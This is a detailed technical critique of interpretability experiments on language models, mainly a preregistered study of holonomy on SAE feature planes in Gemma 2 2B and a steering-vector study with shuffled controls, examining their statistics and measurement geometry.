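The shuffled average $S$ would be near zero even with severe leakage. Every pattern of signs is as likely as its opposite, which produces the opposite vector. If opposite vectors have roughly opposite effects, the effects cancel in the average, however large they are. For example, when all the pair differences are identical, half the shuffled vectors are copies of the real vector and have its full effect, while the other half have the reverse effect. $S$ is then zero, and $R - S$ equals the whole real effect.

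If arbitrary pushes generally tend to raise a score, the design also hides that. Raj steers each behaviour both up and down and counts movement in the intended direction as positive, so a push that raised the score regardless of direction would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down.

The spread of the controls is more informative. At each setting, Raj compared the real vector with the 97.5th percentile of its 20 random and 20 shuffled controls. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

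| Model | Settings | Real vector above random controls | Real vector above shuffled controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 29 | 17 |
| Mistral | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| All | 109 | 105 | 79 |

The real vector failed to clear the random controls at four settings and the shuffled controls at 30, half of them in Llama 3.1. The shuffled controls had the same length and nearly the same average effect as the random ones, so their effects must usually have varied more.

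The real vector cleared Raj's threshold at 72.5% of settings, which is about what we would expect from the Qwen3-14B result, where 98.75% of sign-randomised directions had a smaller effect than the real vector. If the same were true at each of Raj's settings, the real vector would beat all 20 shuffled controls 78% of the time ($0.9875^{20}$), and Raj's threshold is slightly easier than that. The comparison is rough, because the settings share models and behaviours and the proportion of strong shuffled vectors surely varies between them.

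With 20 draws, Raj's experiment could not have detected the problem at any single setting. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048, as in the X-ray study. With the usual interpolation, the 97.5th percentile of 20 numbers lies between the two largest, so a real vector no different from its controls would exceed it at least 4.8% of the time, rather than 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these comparisons as descriptive.

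The cosines would help explain the 30 settings where the real vector fell short, and Raj could compute them from the stored activations without running a model again. Leakage would be the likely reason if only closely aligned shuffled vectors matched the real one. If poorly aligned ones also matched it, correct labels might not be necessary for the effect at those settings.

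## How did the Gemma experiment build and measure its planes?

Sign-flipping can accidentally leave much of the real direction in a shuffled one. In the Gemma experiment, the middle level overlaps with the real level by design, because every mixed-feature plane contains one active feature. Richards also measures how the next layer bends each plane instead of scoring the model's answers.

### The prediction and the three hypotheses

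Richards tested the semantic-concentration prediction that holonomy is larger on planes built from meaningful directions. If this were true, researchers could use holonomy to find the parts of activation space where meaning is dense. The preregistration divides the question into three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Comparison that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-sem | Active-feature planes have more holonomy than the controls | active against mixed, at equal magnitude |
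| H-mag | In-plane magnitude alone explains the differences | high against low magnitude |
| H-grad | Holonomy rises from random to mixed to active | all three levels, at equal magnitude |

H-sem is the main hypothesis, and H-mag is a rival that doesn't involve meaning. H-grad is stricter than H-sem because it also requires planes with one active feature to score above planes with none.

Richards decided in advance how to judge the hypotheses. An effect counts as material if it changes holonomy by at least 25%, which is 0.223 on the natural-log scale. A hypothesis is corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above that threshold, falsified if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive if the interval contains it. "Falsified" can therefore mean either that the effect runs the wrong way or that it is too small to count as material.

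The sample size gives a 90% chance of detecting a 25% effect. If "detecting" means distinguishing the effect from zero, corroborating the hypothesis is much harder, because the whole interval must lie above the threshold. For a 90% chance of that, the true effect would have to be about twice as large on the log scale, or 56% more holonomy ($1.25^2 = 1.56$).

### Six measurements per passage

Richards drew Wikipedia articles at random from WikiText-103, dropped those shorter than 64 tokens and kept the first 64 tokens of the rest. Each base point is the activation at the 64th token after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At each of 390 base points, Richards measured all three plane types at two magnitudes, giving $390 \times 3 \times 2 = 2{,}340$ measurements.

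Because every passage supplies all six measurements, the comparison between plane types takes place within passages. If $H$ is the measured holonomy, the outcome for one passage is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln H_{\text{active}}^{\text{low}} + \ln H_{\text{active}}^{\text{high}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln H_{\text{mixed}}^{\text{low}} + \ln H_{\text{mixed}}^{\text{high}}\right)$$

A passage with unusually high holonomy on every plane raises both halves equally and leaves $y$ unchanged. The main estimate is the average of $y$, adjusted for the angle between a plane's two directions and for how badly the SAE reconstructs the measurement points.

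Richards revised the design once, before looking at any experimental data. Richards had planned the sample size using a variance estimated from activations entering the layer, but the SAE describes activations leaving it. Richards therefore estimated the variance again on reserved passages, recalculated the sample size and froze the design again.

### Choosing the two directions

The feature directions are decoder directions, scaled to length one, from the Gemma Scope SAE for this layer. A simple rule defines each plane type:

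- An active-feature plane uses the two active features with the highest joint strength at the base point.
- A mixed-feature plane uses one active feature and one inactive feature, with the inactive one drawn at random.
- A random plane uses two random directions in activation space.

The feature planes must also pass a check, described below, that excludes pairs nearly parallel after the next layer. If the strongest active pair fails, the next strongest takes its place.

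A typical base point has about 82 active features out of roughly 16,000, which gives about 3,300 pairs of active features and 1.3 million mixed pairs. The active-feature plane uses the strongest usable pair of the 3,300, while the mixed-feature plane depends on a random draw. The two levels therefore differ in how thorough the search was, as well as in the kind of pair sought.

Richards builds a mixed-feature plane separately instead of replacing one direction in an active-feature plane. The mixed-feature plane reuses neither direction from the active-feature plane, so its active feature comes from outside the strongest pair and is probably weaker.

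Nobody inspected the features to see what they respond to. The experiment treats a feature as meaningful at a base point if it is active there. An inactive feature may have just as clear a meaning, but one that is irrelevant to the passage. For example, a feature for online scams still represents scams when the passage is about a species of beetle. The comparison between active and mixed planes is therefore about whether the features' meanings apply to the passage, not whether the directions have meanings at all.

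Several other things change along with it.

| | Active-feature | Mixed-feature | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active features in the plane | two | one | none |
| Source of the directions | SAE decoder | SAE decoder | random draw |
| Choice by strength | strongest usable pair | inactive partner random | none |
| Angle between the directions | depends on SAE training | depends on SAE training | close to 90° |
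| Typical in-plane magnitude | largest | intermediate | much smaller |
| Typical shift needed to match magnitude | smallest | larger | largest |

A difference between active and mixed planes could come from the number of active features, their strength, the angle between them, or the shift that magnitude matching requires. Mixed and random planes also differ in where their directions come from.

### What holonomy measures

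Holonomy is easiest to picture on a globe. If you carry an arrow from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole, without turning it relative to the ground, it comes back rotated by 90 degrees. On a flat field, an arrow carried around any loop this way comes back pointing in its original direction.

The rotation divided by the enclosed area gives the curvature. On a globe of radius 1, the loop encloses an eighth of the surface, an area of $\pi/2$. The rotation is also $\pi/2$ radians, so the curvature is 1. A globe of radius 2 is flatter. The rotation is the same but the area is four times as large, so the curvature is 1/4.

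A plane in activation space is flat, so an arrow carried around a loop in it would not rotate. Richards therefore applies the map $F$ from the final token's activation after layer 12 to its activation after layer 13, with the other tokens held fixed. This map is not linear, so it turns the plane into a curved sheet in the space of layer-13 activations, and the experiment measures the curvature of that sheet. A different later layer would give a different sheet and possibly a different result.

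### From the loop to the score

The measurement starts with a small loop around a centre $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\gamma(t) = \mathbf{c} + \rho\left(\cos 2\pi t\;\mathbf{d}_1 + \sin 2\pi t\;\mathbf{d}_2\right), \qquad \rho = 0.006\,\|\mathbf{h}\|$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are the plane's two directions and $\mathbf{h}$ is the base point. The radius $\rho$ is 0.6% of the activation's length.

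Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$ at each point on the loop. Small steps along $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ move the output along $J\mathbf{d}_1$ and $J\mathbf{d}_2$, respectively. These two vectors span the plane tangent to the curved sheet at that point. They are the columns of $JD$, where $D$ is the matrix with columns $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$.

The dot products of these two vectors form a 2-by-2 matrix called the pullback metric:

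$$M = (JD)^\top (JD)$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the squared lengths of $J\mathbf{d}_1$ and $J\mathbf{d}_2$, and each off-diagonal entry is their dot product. An experimenter can use $M$ to calculate what lengths and areas in the original plane will become after layer 13.

Next comes the transport, which carries a frame of two arrows around the loop. At one loop point the arrows lie flat against the sheet. At the next point the sheet has tilted slightly, so they stick out of it a little. The transport rule replaces each arrow with the nearest one that lies flat against the sheet in its new position. In the plane's own coordinates, this step is

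$$S_i = (J_{i+1}D)^{+}\,J_iD$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian at loop point $i$ and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which finds the closest match. Multiplying the steps in order gives $T = S_{n-1}\cdots S_1 S_0$, the total change in the frame after one circuit.

If the frame came back unchanged, $T$ would be the identity matrix $I$. Richards takes the difference $\Delta = T - I$ and extracts an angle from its off-diagonal entries:

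$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{21} - \Delta_{12}\right)$$

The area is $A = \rho^2\sqrt{\det M}$, without the factor of $\pi$ for a circle, which would be the same for every plane. The final score is

$$H = \frac{|\theta|}{A}$$

Taking the absolute value means the direction of travel around the loop doesn't affect the score. It also means a dome and a saddle can get the same score, although their curvatures have opposite signs.

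The score can be non-zero only if the Jacobian changes around the loop. If layer 13 were linear apart from a constant offset, the Jacobian would be the same at every point, so each $S_i$ would be the identity and every plane would score zero, however strongly the layer stretched it.

### A small example

Suppose layer 13 doubles the length of $\mathbf{d}_1$, leaves the length of $\mathbf{d}_2$ unchanged, and keeps the two perpendicular. Suppose also that the loop has radius 0.1 and that one circuit gives the following $T$:

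$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.002 \\ 0.008 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of $M$ is 4, so the area is $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$. The angle is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.008 + 0.002) = 0.005$ radians, and the score is $0.005/0.02 = 0.25$.

If the layer stretches both directions twice as much and $T$ stays the same, the area becomes 0.08 and the score falls to 0.0625. A plane that the model stretches more therefore scores lower for the same angle. This is correct for a measure of curvature, because the sheet is flatter, just as the larger globe was. But a low score can come from either strong stretching or a small rotation.

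The example also shows a problem with the formula for $\theta$. According to $T$, the first arrow changes from $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.008\,\mathbf{d}_2$. After layer 13, $\mathbf{d}_1$ has length 2, so the addition turns it by $0.008/2 = 0.004$ radians. The second arrow changes from $\mathbf{d}_2$ to $\mathbf{d}_2 - 0.002\,\mathbf{d}_1$. The subtracted part has length 0.004 after the layer, so this arrow also turns by 0.004 radians. The formula gives 0.005 instead.

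The discrepancy arises because the formula treats $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ as perpendicular and equally long, which they generally are not after layer 13. For a small, distortion-free rotation $\varphi$ of the sheet, the published formulas imply

$$\theta = \varphi\;\frac{M_{11} + M_{22}}{2\sqrt{\det M}}$$

The fraction is 1 if the layer stretches the two directions equally and keeps them perpendicular, and larger otherwise. It is 1.25 in the example. It would be 2.13 if the layer stretched one direction four times as much as the other, and 1.15 if it stretched them equally but left them 60 degrees apart.

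Two planes with the same curvature can therefore have different scores. This would bias the comparison between plane types only if the fraction tends to differ between them, which is possible because the types use different rules for choosing directions. Converting $T$ to coordinates in which $M$ is the identity before extracting the angle could avoid the problem.

### Checks on the instrument

Richards excluded any plane with $\det M$ of 0.413 or less, to remove planes whose two directions are almost parallel after layer 13, where small numerical errors could have large effects. He calibrated this threshold on synthetic points before measuring any holonomy. But the determinant depends on length as well as angle, so the rule also favors planes that layer 13 does not shrink much. For example, two directions that stay perpendicular but shrink to 80% of their length have a determinant of $0.8^4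 = 0.410$ and are excluded, while two that double in length and end up only 10 degrees apart have a determinant of 0.48 and are kept.

After freezing the data, Richards tested whether the angle grows in proportion to the loop's area, as it should for small loops on a smooth surface. Doubling the radius should then quadruple the angle, so a plot of $\ln|\theta|$ against $\ln\rho$ should have a slope of 2. Richards measured eight loops (one active-feature and one mixed-feature loop at each of four base points) at half, one and two times the normal radius. The slopes ranged from 1.989 to 2.005.

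This is good evidence that the loops are small enough and that numerical noise does not dominate, at least for those eight. It doesn't test for the overstated angle, because the extra factor is nearly the same at every radius and so barely changes the slope.

### Earlier holonomy measures

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, had already measured holonomy in image classifiers. Their loops consisted of altered images, not altered activations. Around each test image, they found the plane in which its 512 nearest training images vary most and placed 12 points on a small circle in that plane. At each step, they found the rotation that best aligned the network's internal representations of nearby images, then multiplied the rotations together.

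Their method allows only rotations, whereas Richards's transport can include stretching and shear. They also do not divide by area. Both measures give zero for a linear layer, apart from numerical error.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also tested random planes. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, switching from the fitted planes to random ones lowered the score by $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$. This is weak evidence that the choice of plane matters, because a loop of almost zero size, which should score zero, averaged $4.2 \times 10^{-8}$ in the same layer. They add that their fitted planes may not line up with meaningful directions. Richards investigated that question with SAE features.

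Richards describes the Gemma experiment as the first measurement of holonomy inside a transformer language model, as far as the author knows. Two months earlier, however, *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling a language model's ...* (Modenbach, 2026) had defined a holonomy operator for two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small, and studied it on chess problems. Modenbach builds the rotations from the model's final activation and from the probabilities and embeddings of the two most likely next tokens. Richards builds them from the Jacobian between two layers, so the two experiments use "holonomy" for different quantities.

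### Matching the magnitudes

Planes of different types capture different amounts of the activation, so Richards adjusted them to equal in-plane magnitude before measuring holonomy. The magnitude uses the same pullback metric as the area. First the Jacobian is applied to the activation, giving $J\mathbf{h}$. The magnitude is the length of the part of $J\mathbf{h}$ that lies in the plane spanned by $J\mathbf{d}_1$ and $J\mathbf{d}_2$:

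$$\mathbf{a} = M^{-1}(JD)^\top J\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathrm{mag}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top M\,\mathbf{a}}$$

The two entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are the amounts of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ in this projection. With the $M$ from the example and $\mathbf{a} = (10, 30)$, the magnitude is $\sqrt{4 \times 100 + 900} = 36.1$.

Richards chose the targets by finding the range in which the active-feature and mixed-feature magnitudes overlapped, pooling the values in that range and taking their 25th and 75th percentiles. The low target is 32.28 and the high one is 45.00. The projection onto the example plane would have to shrink by 10% to meet the low target and grow by 25% to meet the high one.

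The rescaling follows the formula given earlier, except that the pullback metric now determines the projection and its length:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{h} + \left(\frac{m}{\mathrm{mag}(\mathbf{h})} - 1\right) D\mathbf{a}$$

where $m$ is the target. This $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre of the loop. Richards recomputed the Jacobians at the points on the new loop, so the holonomy describes the geometry there and not at the original activation. The magnitudes are matched using the geometry at $\mathbf{h}$, however, and may no longer be exactly equal by the geometry at $\mathbf{c}$.

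The random planes' magnitudes were too low to match across all three kinds of plane. Under the preregistered fallback, the experiment compared only active-feature planes with mixed-feature planes, and H-grad was undefined.

Richards still measured the random planes at both targets, which produced 780 of the 2,340 measurements. These 780 are only descriptive, because Richards had to stretch the planes' projections well beyond their natural range. In the notation used earlier, the experiment can estimate $R - S$ at equal magnitude, but not $S - N$ or $R - N$.

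### How far the loops lie from real activations

Even the feature planes needed considerable adjustment. Richards reports the distance from the original activation to the loop's centre in loop radii. Each radius is 0.6% of the activation's length, so multiplying a distance by 0.006 gives it as a fraction of that length.

| Distance from activation to loop centre | Active-feature planes | Mixed-feature planes |
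| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10.6 radii (6.4%) | 13.9 radii (8.3%) |
| 95th percentile | 29.7 radii (17.8%) | 52.3 radii (31.4%) |
| Maximum | 87.8 radii (52.7%) | 145 radii (87.0%) |

The loops are small, but most are not close to the activation that supplied their directions. A typical active-feature loop has a diameter of 1.2% of the activation's length, and its centre is 6.4% of that length away from the activation. In a steering experiment, a shift of 6% to 8% would be fairly weak and a shift of 31% would be strong.

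The mixed-feature loops are usually further away, so magnitude matching has introduced a new difference between the two levels. Location also complicates the test of H-mag. The high-magnitude and low-magnitude loops use the same kinds of plane but have different centres, so a difference between them could come from location rather than magnitude.

It is hard to tell whether the new centres resemble activations that ordinary text would produce. Richards planned to use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is given how much real activations vary in each direction. That requires an estimate of the variance in all 2,304 dimensions, but 390 activations can cover at most 389 of them. Richards instead used a substitute chosen in advance, the average distance to the nearest real activations. This can identify an isolated point, but it treats every direction alike, so it can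 miss a point that has moved a short way in a direction where real activations hardly vary.

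## What did the Gemma experiment find?

Active-feature planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed-feature planes, the opposite of the prediction Richards tested. The table gives the main estimates on the natural-log scale and as percentages.

| Comparison | Log difference | 95% interval | Change in holonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active minus mixed, both magnitudes | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 | 26% less (14% to 36% less) |
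| Active minus mixed, low magnitude | −0.241 | −0.395 to −0.088 | 21% less (8% to 33% less) |
| Active minus mixed, high magnitude | −0.348 | −0.513 to −0.183 | 29% less (17% to 40% less) |
| High minus low magnitude | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 | 9% less (20% less to 4% more) |
| Random minus mixed, low magnitude | 0.190 | 0.040 to 0.340 | 21% more (4% to 40% more) |
| Random minus mixed, high magnitude | −0.036 | −0.185 to 0.114 | 3% less (17% less to 12% more) |

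The active-minus-mixed comparison over both magnitudes is the preregistered test of H-sem, the main hypothesis. Given the published intervals, chance could easily explain why the gap looks larger at high magnitude.

Richards averaged logarithms, so the 26% describes a typical ratio between the two planes, and individual passages vary widely around it. The width of the interval implies that the difference in logarithms has a standard deviation of about 1.47 across the 390 passages. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the active-feature plane had less holonomy in only about 58% of passages.

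Much of this spread probably comes from how the score is calculated. Holonomy here is an absolute value, so it can be very close to zero, where its logarithm is a large negative number. If every plane's signed curvature were an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, the gap at one magnitude would have a standard deviation of $\pi/2$, about 1.57. The published intervals imply standard deviations of 1.54 at low magnitude and 1.66 at high magnitude.

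### What "falsified" covers

Richards judged H-sem "falsified" because the whole interval lies below the materiality threshold of +0.223. Richards would have reached the same verdict with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20, even though that interval would mean that active-feature planes have more holonomy, as predicted.

The evidence for a reversal therefore comes from the interval, and the verdict adds no further evidence. The sign of the effect is well supported, because a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 10,000 samples if there were no true difference.

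The size of the decrease is less certain. Richards notes that the estimate, −0.294, lies beyond −0.223, the materiality threshold with its sign reversed. That threshold is on the log scale and corresponds to 20% less holonomy ($1/1.25 = 0.8$). But the interval extends to −0.149, so it includes decreases smaller than the threshold. If the true effect were exactly −0.223, about one sample in six would produce an estimate of −0.294 or lower. If Richards had predicted a material decrease and applied the same rule, the verdict would have been "inconclusive".

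A secondary analysis fits all 2,340 measurements in one model and estimates the active-minus-mixed difference at −0.330, with an interval from −0.424 to −0.235. The interval is entirely beyond the reversed threshold, but it is probably too narrow. The model lets the overall level of holonomy vary by passage, but not the gap between plane types. The published intervals imply that a passage's gaps at low and high magnitude have a correlation of about 0.69, so the second gap adds much less information than an independent measurement would. The primary analysis avoids this problem by averaging the two gaps before comparing passages.

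### Magnitude and the random planes

H-mag, the prediction that larger magnitude raises holonomy, was also "falsified", but the verdict means something different here because the interval includes zero. The interval rules out an increase of more than 4% between the two magnitudes but allows a decrease of up to 20%, so magnitude may still have an effect.

The test also covers a narrow range of magnitudes, since the high target (45.00) is only 39% above the low one (32.28). If holonomy followed a power law in magnitude, the same interval would be consistent with anything from a 79% decrease to a 31% increase in holonomy when magnitude rises tenfold. The result is therefore weak evidence about planes with much smaller magnitudes, such as the random ones.

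Magnitude is still a poor explanation for the gap between active-feature and mixed-feature planes, because Richards compared them at equal magnitude. The matching may have been imperfect, but even with the steepest decrease within the interval, magnitudes would have to be about 54% higher in the active-feature planes to produce a gap of 0.294.

The experiment reached no verdict on H-grad, the prediction that scores rise from random to mixed to active planes, because there was no common support. The descriptive figures do not favor it. At low magnitude, random planes scored highest and active planes lowest, the reverse of the predicted order. At high magnitude, random and mixed planes scored about the same.

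These figures can't establish the reverse order either, because the random-plane loops lie even further from real activations than the mixed-feature loops do. But the name "noise floor" may mislead. Random planes show what the instrument records when nobody has chosen the directions for their meaning, which may not be the lowest possible score.

### What the adjustment did

The primary analysis adjusted for two covariates, the plane's angle and the reconstruction distance (how badly the SAE rebuilds the points on the loop). The estimate was −0.29439 both before and after the adjustment. Richards takes this as evidence that the two covariates do not explain the reversal, but warns that other confounds remain.

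In fact the estimate could not have moved. For passage $i$, let $y_i$ be the holonomy gap and $x_i$ the difference in a covariate between the active and mixed planes. Richards subtracted the average $\bar{x}$ before fitting the regression:

$$y_i = a + b\,(x_i - \bar{x}) + e_i$$

The adjusted estimate is the intercept, $a$. Least squares always gives $a = \bar{y}$, the unadjusted average, because the centred covariate averages zero. Adding more centred covariates doesn't change this.

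Suppose mixed-feature loops lie further from the original activation than active-feature loops, and this difference causes the entire holonomy gap. For example, three passages might have active-minus-mixed distance differences of −2, −3 and −4, and holonomy gaps of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. A passage with equal distances would have no gap, but the centred regression has an intercept of −0.3, the same as the raw average. Removing the effect of distance requires the fitted value where the distances are equal ($x = 0$), which is $\bar{y} - b\bar{x} = 0$.

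Unlike the primary model, the secondary model includes angle and reconstruction distance alongside plane type, so its estimate compares active and mixed planes with the same values of both covariates. Every passage supplies all six measurements, so without the covariates this model would also have given −0.294; with them it gave −0.330. The adjustment made the gap slightly larger, which is reasonable evidence that neither covariate explains it. This evidence depends on the model's assumption that each covariate has the same effect on all three plane types.

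### Distance from natural activations

Mixed-feature loops may lie further from the activations that ordinary text produces. If layer 13 is more sharply curved there, the gap would be geometric and unrelated to meaning.

After seeing the result, Richards checked whether two proxies for this distance predict the size of the gap. Reconstruction distance explains about 0.1% of the variation in gap size across passages, and the average distance to the nearest real activations explains about 0.9%. Richards says that anyone who attributes the reversal to distance must explain why neither proxy tracks it.

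A low percentage does not rule out a covariate as the cause of the negative average gap, because it measures only how much of the variation between passages the covariate explains. If every mixed-feature loop were further out by the same amount, distance would explain none of that variation even if it caused the whole gap. If much of the variation comes from scores that happen to fall near zero, no covariate of this kind will explain much of it.

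A better check multiplies the fitted slope by the average difference in the proxy. Given the published percentage for the nearest-neighbour distance, this product could reach 0.294 only if the average difference between the plane types were about twice its standard deviation across passages, which would be a large imbalance. But noise in a proxy makes the fitted slope too shallow, and this proxy was a substitute for the Mahalanobis distance that Richards had planned to use.

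The Mahalanobis distance might not have settled the question either. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. This match gives both sets the same average squared Mahalanobis distance, so the measure cannot separate them on average. But real activations generally grew in length from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer for each of three models, ranking activations by growth alone placed a real one above a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

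Finlayson and colleagues also give some reason to think that most of the loops in the Gemma experiment were close enough to real activations. They found that each real activation lies in a basin, a region where nearby points stay relatively close together as they pass through the layers. When they rotated an activation in a random direction, the most sensitive points were about 90 degrees away. The median shift in the Gemma experiment, 6% to 8% of the activation's length, can turn an activation by at most 5 degrees, and the shift at the 95th percentile of the mixed-feature loops can turn it by at most 18 degrees. However, they found these basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, and nobody has shown that curvature is uniform inside them.

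### Displacement of the loop centres

Magnitude matching moved the mixed-feature loops further than the active-feature loops. After the main analysis, Richards regressed the holonomy gap on this difference in displacement. The difference explained 0.6% of the variation in the gap, and the interval for the slope (−0.0017 to 0.0163 per radius) includes zero.

The slope also gives an estimate of how much of the average gap of 0.294 comes from displacement. At the midpoint of the slope's interval, 0.0073, the 3.3-radius difference between the median displacements would account for about 0.024 of the gap. The average difference in displacement may be larger, because some mixed-feature loops moved very far. But even with the slope at the top of its interval, that difference would have to be 18 radii to explain the whole gap. A simple linear effect of displacement is therefore unlikely to be the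 main cause.

The regression ignores the direction of the shift. Active-feature planes usually start with larger magnitudes, so matching probably shrank their projections more often and stretched those of mixed-feature planes more often. If shrinking and stretching affect curvature differently, two loops could shift by the same amount and still differ in holonomy.

### Distortion in the transport

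The strongest association Richards found was with transport distortion. The score uses only the angle $\theta$, which comes from the antisymmetric part of $\Delta = T - I$. It therefore doesn't measure stretch and shear, which the symmetric part describes.

Also after the freeze, Richards recomputed the transport for both kinds of feature plane at all 390 base points and related three measures of distortion to the holonomy gap. The robust intervals allow for unequal spread in the data.

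| Difference between active and mixed planes | Variation in the gap explained | Robust interval for the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall size of the transport residual | 39.5% | excludes zero |
| Symmetric part of the residual | 14.5% | includes zero |
| Maximum condition number, a measure of non-orthogonality | 8.2% | excludes zero |

The 39.5% probably overstates the role of distortion. If the residual is $\Delta$ itself, as its name suggests, its squared size is

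$$\|\Delta\|^2 = 2\theta^2 + \|\Delta_{\text{sym}}\|^2$$

The residual then contains the angle that the experiment is meant to explain. Even with no stretch or shear, a plane with a larger angle would have a larger residual, and the regression would show a strong relationship. The symmetric part avoids this circularity, but its association with the gap is much weaker and may be due to chance.

Distortion could still contribute to the gap because the formula for $\theta$ overstates the rotation when layer 13 stretches a plane unevenly. To explain the whole gap, the formula would have to overstate rotation by a factor about 34% larger for mixed-feature planes than for active-feature planes. That would happen if the layer stretched active-feature planes evenly but stretched mixed-feature planes about 2.2 times as much in one direction as in the other. Smaller differences in stretching would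 explain part of the gap.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis designed their measure so that the score stays the same when the representation's coordinates change. Richards's angle, however, can change when a different pair of directions describes the same plane. An active pair and a mixed pair may therefore differ in score partly because of how the directions are arranged within their planes.

Richards considers distortion a possible explanation and interprets it in two ways. Stretch and shear may be contaminating a measurement meant to capture rotation. Or they may be informative, if the model transforms the directions it is using more coherently than the ones it isn't using.

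### What the construction cannot separate

Covariates can't help with the two remaining explanations, because every active-feature plane differs from every mixed-feature plane in both respects.

One possible explanation for the reversal is activation strength, since the active-feature planes use the strongest usable pairs. Directions that the model drives strongly together might lie along smoother parts of its geometry, while an inactive direction might cut across more curved parts. Strength would then produce the reversal regardless of what the features meant. Magnitude matching doesn't rule this out, because it equalises the total size of the projection at the centre of the loop but still uses the directions that were strongest in the original activation.

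The other is the number of active features, two versus one. The effect of a second active feature might be unrelated to what either feature represents.

Replacing an active partner with a random inactive one also breaks up a pair that occurred together. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded from their GPT-2 experiments that a real activation is more than a "bag" of SAE features, because the relationships between features matter. The angle adjustment in the Gemma experiment accounts for one such relationship, the angle within the plane, but not for the angles between the plane's directions and the roughly 80 other features active at that point.

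*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides some independent evidence that planes built from features have unusual geometry. The researchers rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions and recorded how far they had to rotate before the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then fitted an exponent $p$ to the shape of the boundary formed by these crossing points. A value of 2 gives an ellipse, meaning the model does not single out the two chosen directions. A higher value means the model is less sensitive to mixtures than to the pure directions.

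Contrastive directions, which are built like steering vectors, gave a $p$ of about 2.3 across six models. SAE decoder directions, tested only in Gemma 2 9B, also gave a $p$ above 2, but closer to 2 than the contrastive directions did. Random directions and principal components gave about 2. The effect is modest. With $p = 2.3$ and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction needs alone.

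This makes it more plausible that feature planes and random planes differ geometrically for reasons other than magnitude, but it doesn't explain why active planes differ from mixed ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the 33 SAE features that were most active over 10,000 short texts, without requiring them to be active at the points they tested. If all decoder directions are special in this way, both of Richards's feature planes have the property.

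### How much weight the result can bear

The result comes from one preprint by an independent researcher, who tested one model, one layer and one SAE on English Wikipedia text. Nobody appears to have replicated it yet. The experiment did not measure the model's behaviour, so it cannot show whether holonomy affects what the model writes.

The Gemma experiment's records are unusually complete. Richards fixed the hypotheses, threshold and analysis before inspecting the data, and published both versions of the preregistration along with the passages, measurements and analysis scripts. Richards is therefore unlikely to have chosen a favourable analysis afterwards, especially since the result contradicts the prediction. Preregistration does not protect against design faults, such as a centred adjustment that cannot move the estimate or an angle that depends on the choice of directions. Richards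 also discloses substantial use of AI assistants for code, review and writing, and reports having checked every figure, which others can also do using the public code and data.

Other researchers have measured loops in language models, but none tested the same thing as Richards. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) builds its steps from Jacobians, as Richards does, but its loops run between token positions and layers instead of around a plane in one activation space. Modenbach reports that curvature relates to meaning in chess problems, where the resulting transformations group by region of the board and reflect the importance of the pieces. This does not contradict Richards, because Modenbach derives the curvature from the model's two most likely next tokens.

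The closest comparison with a shuffled control is in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026). They linked sentences that state facts, including paraphrases of the same fact, into closed loops. They fitted eight directions to each sentence's activations, found the rotation that best aligned each sentence's directions with those of the next, and multiplied the rotations around the loop. Their score measures how far the combined rotation is from no rotation. For the shuffled control, they reassigned paraphrases among facts that involve the same relation and refitted everything, 20 times per model.

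| Model | Real paraphrases | Shuffled average | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 2.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.24 |

Completely random rotations would score about 4, and all four models score far from that. None of their scores can be distinguished from the shuffled control. Grant and Wang conclude that the rotations reflect the type of relation, which survives the shuffle. They could not detect any dependence on the particular facts, but their test was weak because it used only 11 loops per model and fitted eight directions from six tokens per sentence. The scores were also still falling as they added tokens, so part of what they measured was noise.

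## Which further controls would show that meaning is responsible?

Comparing real, shuffled and random directions cannot by itself show that meaning is responsible. For each possible result, the table gives the strongest conclusion the comparison justifies and one explanation that doesn't involve meaning.

| Result | Strongest justified conclusion | Remaining non-semantic explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
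| Real above shuffled, shuffled above random | Correct labels or pairings raise the score, and so does the method of building the directions | The labels go together with something else, such as the length of the answer |
| Real equal to shuffled, both above random | Directions built this way score highly whatever their labels | Activations vary more along these directions |
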